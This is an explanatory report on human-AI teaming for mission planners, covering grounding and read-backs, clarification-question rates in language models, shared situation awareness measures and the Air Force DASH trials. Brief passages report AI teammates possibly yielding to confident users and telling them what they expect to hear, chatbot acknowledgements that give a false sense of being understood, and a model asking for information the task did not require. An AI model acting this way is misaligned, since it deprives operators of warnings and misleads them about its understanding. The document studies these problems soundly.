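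The evidence on speed is weaker. Average completion times were shortest at the third level and rose at the fourth, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues also point out that 83% of the students did not get their fastest time at the highest level, but with four levels, chance alone would produce about 75%.

The agent in this experiment never made mistakes, so errors cannot explain the poor coordination. But Johnson and colleagues deliberately had it report unusually little, only whether it had finished a task, so their results do not show that an independent agent that explained its actions would cause the same problems. The blocks task also had no emergencies, so the experiment is not evidence against automatic braking.

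A planner can act alone in an emergency and still involve the operator in what comes next. Robot 1 needs no approval to swerve off the track to avoid a truck, which takes a second. But the swerve may also make the robot ten minutes late to the bridge, and the planner should tell the operator about the delay as soon as the robot is safe.

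## Asking, answering and confirming in dialogue

When a planner reports a delay, it needs some sign that the operator has read the message and understood it correctly. People constantly look for such signs in conversation, a process that the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described in 1991 and called *grounding*. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises grounding as how people establish that they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. For example, a pilot and a controller have to agree on an exact altitude, but two people choosing where to patrol may need only "somewhere near the river".

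Suppose a planner is directing several aircraft in a search for a missing truck. It reports that Aircraft 1 is searching the north road. Two roads run north from the base, so the operator asks which one it means, and the planner answers that it means the quarry road. The operator corrects it, because a witness saw the truck on the river road. The planner acknowledges the correction by stating its new plan: Aircraft 1 will leave the quarry road now and search the river road from the ford to the farm, starting at 14:10.

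If the planner had replied only "Understood", the operator would have known only that the message had arrived. The restated plan lets the operator compare what the planner will do with what the operator meant. It also contains two details, the ford and the farm, that the operator never mentioned and may want to change. If the operator had approved the first report without checking, the aircraft would have kept searching the wrong road while both sides appeared to agree.

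People try to keep the total effort of a conversation low. They often start with a rough description and let the listener ask for more, or give complicated information in instalments and check each one. Poelitz and colleagues cite experiments by Robert Krauss in which people describing unfamiliar patterns to each other needed fewer words as they settled on shared names. After the exchange about the truck, "the river road" is enough for this operator and planner. An operator who takes over at the next shift missed that exchange and may still call the road "the north road".

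### Volunteering information and asking for it

In team research, *pushing* information means volunteering it and *pulling* information means requesting it. A planner pushes when it warns that an aircraft's battery is low, and an operator pulls by asking how long the aircraft can stay. Barnes and colleagues write that each team member has to know when to push and when to pull.

Members of good teams need to ask less because they learn what the others will need and send it in time. A question takes two messages and a wait, and people can only ask for information they know they lack. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) measured part of this delay in a simulator where three-person crews flew an uncrewed aircraft. Crew members using text chat took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a message. At that rate, a question and its answer would take 21 seconds,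 plus typing time. Crews with shorter delays also tended to perform better.

In a later experiment, 20 crews flew five missions each. As crew members gained experience, they volunteered more updates about their own status. They also seemed to ask fewer questions about one another's status. The average fell from 12.5 in the first mission to 8.3 in the fifth, although the evidence for this fall is weaker (p = 0.10).

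Volunteering more information does not always help, since every message takes time to read. Crews that exchanged more suggestions did worse on individual targets, perhaps because struggling crews have more to suggest.

### An AI pilot in a human crew

Cooke and colleagues then replaced one member of the crew with software. The crew had to photograph a series of targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the aircraft's speed, heading and altitude, and a photographer operated the camera. The navigator had to tell the pilot about each target, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a speed and altitude for it, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

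The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a cognitive model, a program designed to imitate human memory and reasoning. It acted as the pilot in a crew with humans. The model had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it could not understand the range of messages that people normally send, so the researchers gave its human crewmates templates for writing to it.

Thirty crews took part, in three groups of ten. One group had the AI pilot and another had an inexperienced human pilot. In the third, an experimenter acted as an expert pilot, following a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. They started each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for problems such as missed targets and time spent in an alarm state.

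*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports that crews with an AI pilot performed as well on missions overall as crews with a novice, but processed targets less efficiently. Crews with the AI pilot scored an average of 293, compared with 249 for crews with a novice and 398 for crews with the experimenter. The difference between the AI and novice crews was not statistically significant (p = 0.178).

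The AI crews also asked for information more than they volunteered it, whereas the human crews in the earlier experiment moved toward volunteering more. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* cites research on the same kind of three-person task, in which teams with an artificial agent conversed more rigidly than all-human teams and did worse when something unexpected got in their way. A scoping review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, attributes lower scores for coordinated awareness in human–AI teams to the agent's failure to anticipate, especially during unexpected events. However, Cooke and colleagues list the AI and novice crews as equal in team situation awareness, and both below the experimenter's crews.

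The experimenter's crews improved between the first and fourth missions, while the AI crews got worse between the first and fifth. Part of that decline is uncertain, because the AI stopped responding in four missions and the researchers estimated the missing scores. Well-timed messages probably explain some of the experimenter's results, but the experimenter was also a more experienced pilot, which would have helped even with ordinary communication.

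People may also talk differently to a teammate because they believe it is an AI. In the experiment with 20 crews, the pilot was always human, but the researchers told half of the crews that it was software. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, reported as a preliminary observation that people ignored the supposed AI and wrote to it tersely. But in the final report, the crews who had been told the pilot was software sent about as many messages as the others, made somewhat more suggestions and rated the pilot as a better teammate. Neither result is very secure, because 90% of the navigators and photographers who had been told the pilot was an AI said, when asked afterwards, that they had suspected it was human.

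### From templates to free conversation

Language models have since removed the need for templates like those the AI pilot's crewmates used. In 2024, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory presented COA-GPT, an early example of a planner that uses a language model. A commander describes a mission in text and images, and the model, which also receives military doctrine in its instructions, proposes courses of action within seconds. The commander can then comment in ordinary language and get a revised plan. Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*.

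A revised plan is a kind of acknowledgement, because the commander can check whether it reflects their comment. But the commander can confirm this only for the parts they look at. If the comment was ambiguous, the planner may have picked one meaning without mentioning the other. The new version may also have lost something the commander asked for in an earlier comment.

### How often language models ask

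In everyday use, early chatbots left most of the grounding to their users. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, analysed conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users corrected the chatbot in 18% of their messages, compared with 3% in conversations where a person played the assistant. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In the ChatGPT records, 12% of first turns contained a correction or a rephrased request, but this rose to 30% for turns that immediately followed one.

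The chatbots asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages, as rarely as the people playing assistants did. Their tasks differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that asking few questions can be fine if the assistant understands most requests or asks at the right moments. The chatbots also acknowledged requests more often than the human assistants did, which Shaikh and colleagues say gave users a false sense of being understood.

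More recent studies have tested whether newer models ask when an instruction is unclear:

- *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) removed necessary information from office tasks and gave models a tool for asking the user.
- Poelitz and colleagues replayed a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and the AI has to find it among 24 similar ones.
- Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, made the goals, background information or constraints of 48 computer tasks ambiguous or left them out. They tested each model in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools.

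| Study | Models | How often they asked |
|---|---|---|
| *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* | GPT-5.2 | 52% of sessions |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% of sessions |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% of sessions |
| Poelitz and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% of instructions |
| | GPT-5 | 16.7% of instructions |
| | GPT-5.5 | 6.2% of instructions |
| Huang and colleagues | Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5–10.7% of runs in three harnesses, 26.6% in the fourth |

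The rates cannot be compared between studies, because a session contains many chances to ask and an instruction contains only one. Within the puzzle study, the newest model asked less often than its predecessor, so newer models do not necessarily ask more. The newest models in these studies date from mid-2026, and later ones may behave differently. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the same five models asked more than twice as often in one harness as in the others, so designers can influence how often a planner asks without changing the model.

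Models can also ask too late. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively. By then, an aircraft on a mission might be halfway to the wrong road.

Models' failure to notice unclear instructions only partly explains the low rates. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise ambiguous questions when told to judge them but rarely asked about the ambiguity when answering. Models in the Claude family asked the most. In the puzzle game, the models' own estimates of their uncertainty rose sharply when instructions became vaguer. But the estimates barely changed when the researchers added more pieces resembling the right one, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The models often chose a look-alike with almost as much confidence as they had in the right piece. A planner with this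 weakness might ask what "go north" means but confidently send an aircraft along the wrong one of two similar roads.

Even a model that asks questions fairly often may ask about the wrong things. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had a complete order number but still asked for the customer's account number, which the task did not require. In another, it had to "finalize" something, which could have meant saving it or sending it. It chose to save, which was safe, but did not ask which was intended.

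Missing or ambiguous constraints are the hardest case for agents. When Huang and colleagues left out a task's constraints, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did with full instructions (77.5% against 77.0%), but every completed task violated at least one of the missing constraints. Some of these violations are unavoidable, because an agent cannot follow a constraint it has no information about. But when the constraints were stated ambiguously, the agents still violated them in about half of all runs.

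Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer from runs of the same task with full instructions, without actually answering the agents' questions. They estimated that answers to those questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An operator should therefore state limits such as no-fly zones at the start, because a planner is unlikely to ask about them and may produce a plan that looks complete without them.

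### Instructions that change over many messages

An operator rarely gives a planner all the relevant information at once, and language models have had trouble combining information spread over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems. A simulated user either gave the full instructions in one message or revealed them bit by bit. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models' best attempts declined only modestly, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and keep it after new information had shown it was wrong.

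The way the information arrived was the main cause. When Laban and colleagues listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and with users who also changed their minds. In the hardest version, the simulated user revealed two details, revised two others and switched tasks twice. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of school maths problems from a single message but 80.5% after these six changes. Its score fell less on software tasks, from 86% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 86% to 84%.

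The type of change made a large difference. These are GPT-5.5's scores on the maths problems when only one type occurred, twice in each conversation:

| Change during the conversation | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The user adds a detail | 96% |
| The user revises a detail | 97% |
| The user switches to a related task | 87.5% |

In 2025, by comparison, Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 71% on problems from the same collection when details came one at a time. Newer models seem much better at absorbing additional details, although that study generally split each problem into more pieces. They still struggle when the user switches tasks, partly because they lose track of what the user wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current goal, it was right 96% of the time after two revised details but only 82% after two switches.

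The remaining difficulty is acting on the goal. GPT-5.5 scored 65% on database questions with task switches. Restating everything the user currently wanted at each turn raised the score to 75%, still below the 80% the model achieved from a single message.

Neither study involved missions, and Tack and colleagues' simulated users mostly followed a script, so a model gained nothing by asking them a question. But the results suggest that an operator can change a priority or deadline mid-conversation fairly safely, while switching tasks, such as from searching for the truck to escorting an ambulance, is riskier. After such a switch, it would be sensible to start a new conversation with one complete statement of the current goal and limits.

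### What agreement can hide

A planner can sound equally confident whether or not it has understood the operator. Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people could tell the difference. They showed 210 participants recorded moves from the puzzle game, in which a person had described a piece and GPT-4.1 had chosen one. The AI had often replied by repeating the person's vague description. Participants took the person's role and decided whether to accept each move or intervene, for example by undoing it or asking the AI to check.

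Each participant saw one of five versions. Some versions added a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen, and some also expressed doubt. In one of these, the researchers used the correct answers to place the doubt on about half of the wrong moves. In another, they placed it wherever the AI's estimate of its own uncertainty was high. The last column gives the sensitivity measure *d′*, calculated from the group averages. A value of zero means that people could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

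| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.0 |
| Message and description | 79% | 57% | 0.6 |
| Message, description and doubt placed using the answers | 74% | 36% | 1.0 |
| Message, description and doubt placed using the AI's own estimate | 60% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 0.9 |

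With the original message, people accepted nearly every move. The description helped them reject many more wrong moves, while they rejected almost no additional correct ones. Adding doubt in the right places helped further, but that required knowing which moves were wrong, which a real planner doesn't. When the doubt was based on the AI's own estimate, people rejected more correct and wrong moves alike, and judged the moves less well than with the description alone.

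The AI was wrong on nearly two-thirds of these moves, far more often than any planner an operator would keep using. People might check descriptions less carefully when a planner is usually right, as Gegoff and colleagues found with explanations. Also, the participants judged recordings, so their decisions did not affect the game.

Still, the result supports the old safety practice of reading instructions back, which pilots do so that air traffic controllers can catch mistakes. A planner can do the same, but repeating the operator's words is not enough. If the operator asks for a search of "the north road", the reply "Searching the north road" is as ambiguous as the instruction. With "Aircraft 1 will search the river road, from the ford to the farm", the operator can tell which road the planner has chosen.

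A read-back could also list the limits the planner is working under, or state that there are none. An operator who reads "No restrictions on where aircraft may fly" might remember the hospital's landing zone. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but it addresses the gap their agents rarely asked about.

### When the operator and the planner disagree

A read-back sometimes shows that the planner understood the operator correctly but still recommends something else. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues propose in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (2026) that the nature of such a conflict depends on the person's mental model of the AI. Someone who sees the AI as a tool will treat the disagreement as a technical matter, such as which data the AI used or how it weighted them, and can settle it by examining the evidence. Someone who sees it as a teammate may take the disagreement more personally,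 as a lack of support or a sign that the AI is exceeding its role, and settling it then requires dialogue that considers the person's point of view.

Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary because conflicts of the second kind are new and there is little evidence about them. They do cite a simulated mission in which US Air Force fighter pilots collaborated better with an automated teammate when its messages conveyed goodwill.

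Suppose the operator has ordered a search of the river road, but the planner still recommends the quarry road. The planner could say, "The latest sighting in my data is from the quarry road at 13:20. Do you have a later one?" An operator who thinks of the planner as a tool can compare that sighting with their own, and one who thinks of it as a teammate can see that it has a reason for objecting and is leaving the decision to them.

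Operators often end a disagreement by ignoring the system and relying on their own judgement, according to Matthews and colleagues. This is quick and sometimes right, but the operator loses the benefit of whatever the system does better and learns nothing about how to work with it. The planner's information also stays uncorrected, so the planner may recommend the quarry road again ten minutes later. Giving a short reason with the rejection, such as "Witness saw it on the river road at 13:40", would take a few seconds and prevent that.

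A planner can also give in too easily. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) suggests, but does not test, that AI teammates may be more compliant than people in a conflict and may sometimes tell users what they expect to hear. If this is true of planners, an operator could lose a useful warning just by sounding certain.

The operator has final authority, but the planner can follow an order and still state its objection: "Aircraft 1 will search the river road as ordered. It will return with 8 minutes of battery, and your minimum is 15." The operator might accept the risk or end the search early, at the mill. They might also explain that the minimum was for yesterday's weather, and the planner should then update it and withdraw the warning.

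## Measuring shared awareness

A read-back shows whether an operator and a planner understood one message in the same way. Testing whether they understand the whole mission in the same way requires a broader measure, and researchers disagree about what it should be. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) says that new systems are commonly required to improve situation awareness, but that testers have no standard way to measure it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which summarises 14 earlier reviews, counts 38 tools. The best-known were designed for people, so the planner needs a separate test.

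### Testing the operator

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. A researcher freezes a simulated mission at unpredictable moments and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions at all three levels of awareness, such as where Robot 1 is, whether its delay matters and when it will reach the bridge. The researcher checks the answers against the simulator's records. Vogl and colleagues similarly froze their simulation to question Army pilots.

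SAGAT freezes the task and blanks the screens before asking questions, so operators cannot look up the answers. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen, in *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, list the usual objections: the freezes interrupt the task, the questions can alert people to things they had not been following, and the blank screens may make it a memory test. An operator who always checks the map before acting might forget a robot's position and still work safely. SAGAT is also unsuitable for real missions because they cannot be frozen.

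In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator answers questions while the mission continues and the displays stay on. The operator accepts each question when ready, and the researcher records the answer and how long it took. This credits operators who know where to look for information. But the questions add work, and operators can put them off until a quiet moment, so the busiest periods may go untested. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found that SPAM worsened performance or workload in six of 15 studies, while the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) did so in none of 11.

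Endsley also compared how often each method detected a difference that researchers expected, such as one between two displays. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. SAGAT did so in 94% of the studies that followed the recommended procedure and 85.5% of all 152 SAGAT studies.

Self-rating is much cheaper. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators fill in a questionnaire after the mission, and the score combines three ratings:

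SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation required, and supply is how much the operator could give it. An operator who rates understanding at 6 out of 7, demand at 4 and supply at 5 gets a score of 7. On a busier mission, the same operator might understand just as much but rate demand at 6, and the score would fall to 5. SART therefore mixes awareness with workload. It also relies on operators to know what they have missed, so one who never heard about a flooded track can sincerely give the top rating for understanding. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies that compared SART with question-based tests found no significant correlation.

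Eye tracking can run throughout a mission without interrupting the operator with questions, but it measures only perception. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation. Brain recordings might also capture comprehension and projection. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of brain recording as a possible substitute for freezing the task.

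Harris and colleagues describe a way to measure fighter pilots' awareness without interrupting the mission. Afterwards, an instructor replays the recordings, stops at important decisions and asks what each pilot had understood at the time. Each answer scores 1 if it matches what happened and 0 if it doesn't. However, pilots who have seen how the fight ended may misremember what they knew earlier.

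### Testing the planner

Gao and colleagues point out that researchers have treated SA as something to measure in people, and the machine as one more thing for them to be aware of. The Autonomous Squad Member experiments, for example, questioned only the human participants. In some ways a planner is easier to test than a person, because software can save a copy of its state when the mission freezes. Researchers can then score the operator and the planner on the same questions.

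The researcher checks perception by comparing the planner's logged position for Robot 1 with the true one. To check comprehension, the researcher looks in the log for a record that the robot is late and that the delay threatens the mission. To check projection, the researcher can let the simulation run on and compare the predicted arrival time with the actual one. The operator and the planner need the same margin of error. If an answer within 200 metres counts as right for the operator, it should also count as right for the planner, since the planner's coordinates may be precise to the metre but ten minutes old.

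A planner that uses a language model can also answer in words, but its answer may not match the data behind its plan. When asked about priorities, it might correctly reply that the patrol now needs early warning, while its optimiser still gives timeliness the old weight of 0.2. The researcher should score the answer and the stored value separately, because the operator relies on the answer while the route depends on the stored value. The researcher would also be wise to question a copy of the planner, because asking the original about a flooded track could prompt it to replan, much as SAGAT questions can alert a pilot.

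Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, doubt that any such test could show shared awareness. They argue that autonomous systems cannot share awareness with people, partly because they cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise. That claim fits poorly with planners that answer "Why not use the robot?" by working out what would happen if the robot were used. In any case, the researcher only has to score whether the planner's stored information is right.

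### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a researcher freezes the bridge mission and asks ten questions that matter to both the operator and the planner.

| Result | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 6 |
| Only the operator right | 2 |
| Only the planner right | 1 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 1 |

The operator and the planner give the same answer to seven of the ten questions, so agreement is 70%. One of those shared answers is wrong, so accurate shared awareness is 60% by Saner and colleagues' rule. Harris and colleagues also score accuracy and similarity separately, checking a team's accuracy against the facts and its similarity by comparing each pair of pilots.

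Agreement can increase while the team loses information. Suppose the operator stops thinking independently and adopts all of the planner's answers. Agreement rises to 100%, but the operator's right answers fall from eight to seven. Accurate shared awareness rises from 60% to 70%, because the operator gains the one fact that only the planner had. But the team loses the two facts that only the operator had, one of which might have been that the track was flooded. The number of questions that at least one side answers correctly falls from nine to seven. A researcher who reported only the shared score would record this as progress, so each side's own score is needed as well.

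The separate scores also show how much overlap to expect by chance. The operator was right on 80% of the questions and the planner on 70%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. Both were actually right on 60%, which is barely higher, so the overlap is no evidence that the two have been communicating well.

An experiment shows how the timing of a measurement can hide differences in awareness. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh asked 90 people to decide whether to land a probe on Mars, giving them scripted advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some participants first saw information about dust storms, satellites and the angle of entry, and others did not. They used agreement with the AI as a "crude measure" of shared SA.

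Before seeing the AI's decision, people without the extra information tended to agree with it 60% to 85% of the time, and people who had the information 80% to 95% of the time. After they saw the decision, average agreement was about 90% whatever information they had, because the less informed people changed their minds more often. Measuring only final agreement would have suggested that everyone was equally aware. The AI was always right in this experiment, so agreeing with it was the same as being correct, and switching did no harm. With a planner that is sometimes wrong, switching would lead people to adopt its mistakes.

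### Three accounts of what to measure

The ten-question test assumes that both sides need the same answers, in line with Endsley and Jones's definition of shared SA. They argue that coordinated action depends on such a common picture. If the operator needs the bridge covered from 14:00 and the planner has recorded 14:30, the bridge will go unwatched for half an hour even if both do everything else well. The National Academies committee adds the practical advantage that researchers already have well-developed objective tests of shared SA, while shared mental models are hard to measure. This account implies giving both sides a test like SAGAT and scoring accuracy question by question.

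Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, start instead from the whole system of people and devices. In their example, a handheld analyser detects toxic gas above a set threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the level and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, realises there is a risk and orders the crew back to their vehicles. The commander never sees the reading, and the analyser has no information about the crew, yet together they produce the right response. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues conclude that people and devices with different purposes need different views, which only have to be compatible. They warn that looking for shared awareness could direct attention to the wrong parts of a task.

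Endsley and Jones's definition answers part of this criticism because it never required everyone to know everything. The firefighter and the commander both know the fact they both need, that the building is dangerous. The example also depends on the commander interpreting a pause correctly. Stanton and colleagues accept that communicating through custom may cause problems for people new to a system. A planner that receives only typed messages would miss the pause.

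Supporters of the distributed account still defend it. *Let the reader decide* (2015) calls it a new paradigm and argues that a growing number of studies favour it. Gao and colleagues think it suits human–AI teams because an AI teammate has properties of both a person and a device. They also emphasise that teammates need to exchange only information the recipient can interpret and use.

Stanton and colleagues measure distributed awareness by mapping who needs which information, and when. They studied a simulated operations room for a Royal Navy frigate, interviewed an expert about the decisions made during an air attack, and extracted the items of knowledge involved. They then linked the items in a network and marked which ones each phase of the mission used. On the bridge mission, a similar map could show whether the flood report had reached whichever side was choosing the route. In the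 ten-question example, the nine questions that at least one side answered correctly would earn some credit under this account, provided that the side that needed each answer had it. The difficulty is that someone has to judge whether two different views are compatible, meaning that they would lead to actions that fit together, and compatible views can both be false.

Cooke holds that team cognition lies in the team's interaction, in who tells whom what and when. Knowledge measured at one moment soon goes out of date, but a team that communicates well can replace it. According to Humr and colleagues, Gorman and others emphasise in related work that information must reach the right team member at the right time and place.

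This account implies that researchers should test how the team responds to a planted disruption. For example, an experimenter could secretly cut off Robot 1's position reports, then record who noticed, whom they told, what the team did and how long the bridge went unwatched. Suppose the planner detects the missing reports at 14:05 but does not mention them until 14:12, and the operator sends an aircraft a minute later. The experimenter could see from the record that the planner took seven minutes to report the problem. Questioning the operator and planner at 14:15 would not reveal this delay, because both would answer correctly by then.

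A planted disruption tests the whole team without anyone having to decide what the planner is aware of. But it tests only what the disruption affects, and people start to expect disruptions if a mission includes more than a few. A team can also succeed by luck or fail because it has no spare aircraft. A defender of the other accounts could add that a team can communicate well and still be wrong. For example, the operator and the planner might promptly confirm to each other that they are searching the quarry road when the truck is on the river road.

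Researchers can combine these methods. In the case of the late robot, they could question both sides before and after the exchange and record the messages. The answers would show whether each side ended up knowing about both the delay and the new urgency, and the messages would show where any missing fact got lost.

### Does awareness predict performance?

The National Academies committee cites 47 studies linking SA to performance, all from Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, report that 89% of studies with objective measures in that meta-analysis found that SA was predictive, with an average correlation of 0.46.

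Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that the method behind these figures exaggerates the link. Endsley counted a paper as fully predictive if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant, and left the non-significant ones out of the average. Most of the papers reported several correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in these papers, a single test has about a 41% chance of being significant. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. A modest link would therefore produce a high proportion of "predictive" papers.

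When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 reported correlations from 38 of the papers, the average correlation between awareness and performance fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The share of the variation in performance that awareness accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, fell from about 21% to 8%. They also point out that Endsley used a similar counting rule to compare how well SAGAT and SPAM detect differences, so Endsley's percentages may be too high as well.

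Endsley counters that different aspects of awareness should predict different aspects of performance. That is reasonable, since knowing the weather may have little to do with how quickly an operator answers the radio. But researchers have to choose which aspects of awareness and performance to pair before they know which correlations are significant.

A larger meta-analysis by Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. The plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some tasks greater awareness may come with no improvement in performance, or even a slight decline. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, also found a moderate positive link. A display that improves an operator's awareness may therefore not improve mission performance, so researchers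 need to measure both.

The benefit may also shrink as awareness improves. Harris and colleagues report that teams in simulated air combat gained most from the first increases in accuracy and less from later ones. Successful teams also had more similar awareness, but part of this similarity may result from success, because pilots who have gained the advantage find it easier to keep track of the fight.

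Very little of this evidence comes from teams that include an AI. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found 2,860 studies of SA, more than half of them about driving, healthcare or aviation. Only three of the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-analysed measured awareness and performance in teams. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023) found a correlation of 0.35 between team cognition and performance across 107 studies, but team cognition is broader than SA, and the settings included boardrooms, cockpits and locker rooms.

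The National Academies committee cites four studies in which shared SA predicted team performance, but it says the field's methods were developed for human teams and could be applied to human–AI teams. It also lists how much shared SA people need with an AI system as a question for future research. The Mars experiment involved advice from a supposed AI but cannot answer that question because its measure of shared awareness was the same as getting the decision right.

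## AI planning aids in exercises and operations

Armed forces that have tried AI planning aids outside the laboratory have published many figures on speed and very few on situation awareness. The best-documented trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which began in April 2025. In each two-week sprint, software teams from several companies and the Air Force build prototype tools in Las Vegas. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces, then use the tools in a simulated conflict.

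### The DASH trials

| Trial | What the software did | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Worked out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable | Teams decided seven times faster | Errors on a par with people's |
| July 2025 | Ranked the assets available for a task | 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | Errors on a par with people's |
| September 2025 | Proposed full courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | 97% of the best tool's options viable, against 48% of people's |
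| May 2026 | Combined three such tools | Five or six tasks in the time of one | Analysis still under way |

The first DASH sprint has the clearest published design. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the prototypes. Some of the sevenfold gain may therefore have come from practice. Having half the crews start with the prototypes would have helped to rule this out. Henley writes for the public affairs office of the Air Force wing involved in the trials, and gives only anecdotal evidence that the tools helped people process information.

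A reporter watched part of the second sprint. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a battle manager who received a task chose from a ranked list of suitable assets. The software could account for the commander's intent when ranking assets, and it often displayed the reasons for the ranking.

The lists included assets from other services that battle managers would not have considered. One battle manager, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, usually thought of using a crewed reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, but realised that a space-based sensor might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A tool can therefore propose a good option that its operator is poorly equipped to judge. Another battle manager said the stated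 reasons gave people more confidence, but the experiments on complacency showed that people can become more willing to agree without catching more mistakes.

Some of the software's options were unworkable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said, as an example, that the software might match a task with an infrared sensor even though the sky was cloudy. He expected people to have to check such options "for the foreseeable future".

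The published speeds for this sprint vary widely. Claude's figures, roughly eight seconds for the software and 16 minutes for people, make the software about 120 times faster, while Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, put it at 16 times. Claude also said the software produced ten options and the human team three. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as people. The figures may come from different tools, or some may include the operator's time.

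Weather came up again in the third sprint, which covered problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) explains that the simulation did not fully include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% score therefore does not show that the tools had overcome the weakness Claude described.

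That score also compares the best tool with typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that "at least one" of the tools was faster than the humans and made fewer errors, but that wording doesn't establish how the others did. The score also rates the options the software proposed, before any operator had chosen or changed one. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of these options "80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. The share of operator-approved plans that were sound would be a more useful figure.

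### Time to check

In the July 2025 sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. No operator could examine them all, so in practice the ranking determines which ones a person considers.

Checking even a few options reduces the gain in speed. Suppose a tool takes eight seconds to produce a list on which 70% of the options are sound, which is roughly what one company's tool achieved in that sprint. If an operator takes two minutes to check each option and approves the first sound one, they will check 1.4 options on average, and the whole process will take about three minutes. That is around five times faster than 16 minutes, whereas producing the list alone is 120 times faster.

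The operator in this example never makes a mistake. If they missed a quarter of the unsound options, about the same share as participants missed in the Western Australian experiment, nearly one in ten of the plans they approved would be unsound.

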